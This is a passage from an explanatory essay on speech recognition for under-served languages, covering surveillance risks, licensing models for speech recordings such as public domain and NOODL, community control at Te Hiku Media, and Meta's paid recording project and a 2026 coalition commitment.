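The calculation fails if the software always gets that name wrong. But an eavesdropper has many chances to catch the name, while a farmer who asks one question about a pest has only one chance to be understood.

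False alarms also cause harm. If an agency scans a million calls, 100 of which mention the party, and the software wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it will flag about 10,000 calls by mistake along with the 100 real ones. Speakers of a poorly recognised language would probably face more of these mistakes than speakers of a well-supported one.

Withholding recordings offers limited protection, since a government can easily afford to make its own. Withholding them matters more in a small community, where an agency would need the speakers' help to transcribe anything. Elsewhere, interception laws and services that delete recordings after each call would probably protect callers better than a data licence.

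### Three ways to share recordings

Common Voice puts its recordings in the public domain. Legal researchers in Africa drafted a more restrictive license, the Nwulite Obodo Open Data License (NOODL), to give people in Africa and other developing countries broad rights to use the data, while users from richer countries must agree on something to give in return, such as money or training. A community can also keep its recordings private and publish only a model trained on them.

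| Arrangement | Who can use the recordings | Who gets paid | Who can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public domain (Common Voice) | Anyone, for any purpose | Nobody, once the recording is done | Each speaker, before recording; in practice nobody afterwards |
| Conditional licence (NOODL) | Local developers freely; others after an agreement | The community or its representative, if outside users pay | The licence holder can turn outside users away |
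| Private recordings, open model | The community and its partners | The community, if it sells access or services | The community can refuse requests for data but can't recall the model |

Public release is simplest for a small developer, who needs no lawyer or permission to use the recordings. But volunteers who regret participating can't take back copies that others have already downloaded.

Conditional licences are meant to keep the benefits for local developers while setting stricter terms for large firms, but they are hard to enforce. Outsiders usually can't tell which recordings were used to train a model, and a multinational could qualify as local by opening an office in Nairobi. A language organisation with two employees is unlikely to sue a company on another continent. The conditions will probably work best with companies that care about their reputation or want future cooperation.

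Keeping the recordings private protects the speakers' identities and stories better than the other two arrangements do. But if the model is open, a company can use its transcripts to train another model, which Te Hiku's terms for Kaituhi forbid. Te Hiku therefore controls access to both its data and its tools. The drawback is that a developer who wants to use them for a Māori app has to ask permission first and may be refused.

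Both of the more restrictive arrangements also depend on someone having the authority to decide on behalf of a language's speakers. Five iwi own Te Hiku, so there is a recognised body to give or withhold permission. Nobody has that authority for Hausa or Bengali, which have tens or hundreds of millions of speakers across several countries. Even in a small community, elders may refuse a project that a young mother who speaks no other language would welcome. Bird's principle of self-determination doesn't settle which of them should decide.

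Open data with fair pay for speakers seems the best default for widely spoken languages, because many people could use a service and no single body can represent them. The case for community control is strongest for small languages, where a few recordings can identify a family and speakers have other ways to reach a clinic.

### Paid recording at Meta and the promises of 2026

Meta's Omnilingual ASR project tried to avoid some of the practices that Bird criticises. Local organisations recruited and paid native speakers. The target was ten speakers per language, each recording an hour. Participants could choose from more than 1,500 questions, skip any they disliked and stray from the subject. One began by imagining life as a bird and ended by describing in detail how local birds nest. Speakers were told to leave out personal information.

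Keren and colleagues treat payment as only a partial answer. They saw no sign that people felt pressured to take part because they needed the money, but they warn that this could happen. They also note that some communities may prefer to volunteer. They report that their partners want large technology companies to reinvest in language data as well as use it.

Paying speakers and getting their individual consent doesn't settle who controls the recordings. Meta decided to publish the recordings and the models, so the ten speakers of a language, let alone everyone else who speaks it, can't object to a particular use later. The paper calls for "participatory governance and ongoing dialogue, rather than one-time transfers of technology", but a model that anyone can download is, in an important sense, a one-time transfer. The commissioned speech is also a tiny part of all the audio, and Meta had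 not identified the language of about a tenth of the audio used for pretraining, so nobody could consult the communities recorded in that tenth.

The release's version that learns from up to ten examples gives communities more control, because people can try a new language on their own computer without sending recordings to Meta. However, it is too inaccurate for most services.

The joint commitment of September 2026 goes further on paper. Its signatories, who include Masakhane, promise to collect data "responsibly and with consent" and to protect data sovereignty. They also want value to return to communities through local ownership and support for local research. In the same text, published by the Gates Foundation, they promise to "make non-proprietary data open to every builder".

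These promises can conflict, because a community that practises data sovereignty may decide not to open its recordings to every builder. The text doesn't define "non-proprietary", which could allow such limits if it exempts recordings that a community owns. Another signatory, Mozilla Data Collective, runs a platform where contributors set their own terms, so the coalition has at least one way of handling restricted data. Te Hiku Media is not a signatory.

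The headline goal counts only the people served, so a community that declines to take part looks the same as one that nobody has reached. A funder under pressure to meet the target would have a reason to keep asking, or to ask someone more likely to agree. The coalition could reduce that pressure by listing the languages whose communities have declined and leaving them out of the target.
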